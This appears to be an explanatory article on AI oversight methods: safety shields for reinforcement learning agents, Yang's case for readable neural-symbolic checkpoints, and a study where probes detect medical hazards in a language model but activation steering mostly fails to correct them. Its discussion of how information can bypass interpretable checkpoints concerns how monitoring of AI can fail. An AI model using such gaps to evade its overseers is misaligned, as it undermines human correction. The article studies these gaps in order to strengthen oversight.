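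The shield needs accurate facts as well. Alshiekh and colleagues also shielded an agent that plays the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent saw only the pixels, but the shield read the depth and oxygen level from the game's simulator. A car has no such source for "pedestrian ahead". If a learned network supplies that fact, the shield will rely on the network's mistakes, including any caused by names whose meanings have shifted during joint training.

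Refunds are better suited to a shield. A limit on the total refunded per order works like a simple shield, and the amounts and order numbers it needs come from the shop's own records.

### Learning the odds from samples

Simple ranges do not capture the uncertainty in many environments well. A robot on a wet floor may slip once in a thousand steps, and forbidding every action that could lead to a fall would stop it from moving. Shields for such cases limit the probability of breaking a rule. Earlier versions required exact probabilities, but *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from samples.

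Estimating how likely something is from the share of samples in which it happened is risky when the samples are few. The table applies the formula they use, at 95% confidence, to an action that has never yet gone wrong.

| Attempts, all safe | Simple estimate of the risk | Highest risk that fits the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 31% |
| 100 | 0% | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0.04% |

A robust shield uses the worst probabilities within these ranges and permits only choices whose worst-case risk of a violation stays within a set limit. Suppose the limit is 1% and the robot also has a completely safe alternative. After 100 safe attempts, the shield would let the robot choose the uncertain action at most about 28% of the time, because 28% of the 3.6% worst-case risk is roughly 1%. After 10,000 attempts, the shield would no longer restrict the action.

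Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield permits keeps the risk within the limit. They tested this in two versions of each of three simulated environments, including the game Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state. Shields built from simple estimates often allowed high rewards but frequently missed the required level of safety when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met that level in every test, but they were more cautious and sometimes could not be built when there were too few samples. With more data, the rewards under them came close to those under a shield built from the exact probabilities.

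Each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiments. But the proof applies only to the environment that supplied the samples, which in these tests was a simulator, where trying a dangerous action thousands of times does no harm. If a real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the confidence level doesn't apply to it. Samples alone also can't prove that an event never happens, so engineers have to know in advance which outcomes are possible or assume a minimum probability for every possible outcome.

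Few reinforcement learning projects use shields so far. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this partly to a lack of software. The paper reports only one known tool available for computing shields for probabilistic environments, and presents software that connects it to a widely used programming interface for training agents.

### Checkpoints inside the computation

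A shield can stop a bad action without revealing how the agent arrived at it. Yang (2026) argues in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* that overseers of language-model agents also need to be able to read and change the computation before it produces an output. Yang thinks loops of neural and symbolic parts are the best way to let them do this.

Yang calls the required property generative interpretability. A model has it if its computation passes through intermediate checkpoints that people can understand without a separate decoding tool, and if changing a checkpoint's value changes what the model computes afterwards. Yang compares existing approaches by when people can read them and where the readable parts are.

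| Approach | When people can read it | Where the readable parts are |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, rules | Before the model runs | Throughout |
| Loops of neural and symbolic parts | While it runs | At several checkpoints inside |
| Concept bottleneck models | While it runs | At one checkpoint inside |
| Language models with a chain of thought | While it runs | At the input and output only |
| Probes and similar tools | After it runs | Outside the model |

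Yang argues that oversight needs several internal checkpoints, because a single one shows only one moment in a process of many steps. A reading taken afterwards is too late to stop a harmful output. Yang counts each word or part of a word that a language model generates as a separate computation, so a chain of thought consists of finished outputs. An overseer can reject one of these outputs but cannot trace it to the part of the computation that went wrong.

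Yang thinks making everything readable would be too demanding. Language models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts' directions overlap slightly. If each concept needed a direction that didn't overlap with any other, a network with 4,000 dimensions could hold only 4,000 concepts. Readable checkpoints with ordinary networks between them would avoid this limit.

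Yang's main example is NLProlog, which builds logical proofs but uses a network to score how similar two terms are. Suppose a shop's refund rule covers "broken" goods and a customer writes "cracked". The network might score the two words as 90% similar, and the proof would then contain the step "cracked counts as broken". An overseer can read that step, reject it, and see which conclusions depend on it, but can't see why the network gave that score. Yang's own illustration is also a refund request, with the checkpoint at the amount to be paid.

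Yang argues for more than is needed to prevent harm. A limit in the refund tool's code stops an excessive payment, and it doesn't require inspecting the model's computation. The argument is stronger where somebody needs to find and fix the cause of a failure, or where no rule can tell a good output from a bad one. But Yang's position paper reports no experiment, and its claim that weaker arrangements fail relies heavily on a study of medical triage.

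### Good readings, few corrections

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked whether researchers who can detect a hazard from a language model's internals can also make the model act on it. They used 400 short cases consisting of a patient's message or notes, 144 of which physicians judged to describe a hazard that needed action. Physicians wrote 200 of the cases, and the other 200 were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes.

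In the study, Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in layer of 33,732 named medical concepts, recognised 51 of the hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, recognised 65. A probe on Qwen's activations did far better, ranking a random hazard as more dangerous than a random harmless case 98.2% of the time.

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards while the models were running. In Steerling, they overwrote the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they tried three methods. One raised hazard-related features that a sparse autoencoder had found. The other two pushed the activations, each at a different layer, from the average for missed hazards towards the average for recognised ones. The Steerling figures cover only the cases that physicians wrote.

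| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Recognised hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strong push | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23, weak push | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23, weak push in a random direction | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
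| Qwen, layer 23, strongest push | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The strongest push was the most successful intervention, but it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. That figure may be optimistic, because the researchers calculated the direction from the same cases they tested it on. The table also covers only hazards, so it doesn't show whether the push caused false alarms in harmless cases.

Raising the hazard features changed no answers, although 3,695 features were statistically associated with hazards. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated. But passing activations through an imperfect autoencoder would normally alter some of the wording, so a fault in the set-up could also explain the result.

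These figures also overstate the gap between what Qwen contains and what it does. The researchers counted a hazard as recognised only if the answer included certain phrases, such as "call your doctor", so an answer that advised staff to contact the patient's doctor could count as a miss. Scored with a better set of phrases, Qwen recognised 73% of the hazards instead of 45%. Some of the corrections in the table may also be only changes in wording.

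There are also reasons to be cautious about the probe's score. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that went only by source, calling every physician-written case a hazard and every other case harmless, would score about 83% on the same measure. The probe also reached 96% at the first layer, before Qwen had done most of its processing, so it may have picked up telling words in the text rather than any conclusion Qwen had reached.

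This weakens the claim that the model knew about the hazards and failed to act, although the attempted corrections still failed. Basu and colleagues also suggest that the probe could be used without steering the model, to flag cases for a clinician, who would then decide what to do. Reading a model's activations can support oversight even if changing them does not work, as long as the overseer can intervene somewhere else.

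### More checkpoints or fewer bypasses

Yang cites these results as evidence that tools added after training are poor at correcting models and that a single checkpoint is not enough. The Qwen figures largely support the first claim. Steerling does have a single layer of named concepts, but Basu and colleagues explain its failure differently. Nearly all its concept scores were close to zero, and the concepts contributed very little to the rest of the computation, so most of the information probably reached the output by another route. More layers of named concepts would not help if information could bypass those as well.

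The Steerling result also exposes a weakness in Yang's second condition, that changing a checkpoint must change the later computation. Overwriting the relevant concepts changed Steerling's answers, and the model missed more than half the hazards it had previously recognised. But overwriting random concepts had about the same effect. An overseer needs an edit to have the effect that the concept's name suggests and to leave other answers unchanged. Engineers can test for this as Basu and colleagues did, by editing the relevant concept in some runs and an irrelevant one in others.

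A loop in which a symbolic program carries out the next step is more likely to pass this test, because the program acts only on the symbol. If an overseer rejects "cracked counts as broken", a rule that requires broken goods cannot fire on that basis. But the symbol could still have the wrong meaning. Yang treats a vocabulary that people define in advance as understandable by construction, but a network that learns only from final decisions can use "pedestrian" to mean a red light.

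Yang concedes that nobody knows how to build such a system for all the tasks a language model can handle. Hand-written rules can cover a narrow field. The Cyc project, begun in the 1980s, tried to write down general knowledge but never matched the range of today's language models. Yang hopes to merge and extend existing symbolic systems automatically. Most loops of neural and symbolic parts also follow a fixed workflow designed for one task.

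Designers would also have to decide which knowledge to represent in symbols. Some questions can be settled by an exact rule, such as whether a purchase is less than 90 days old. Others are matters of degree, such as whether a hairline crack that does not leak makes a coffee machine "broken". A symbolic checkpoint has to record a yes or a no, and the network's reasons for choosing one would remain hidden.
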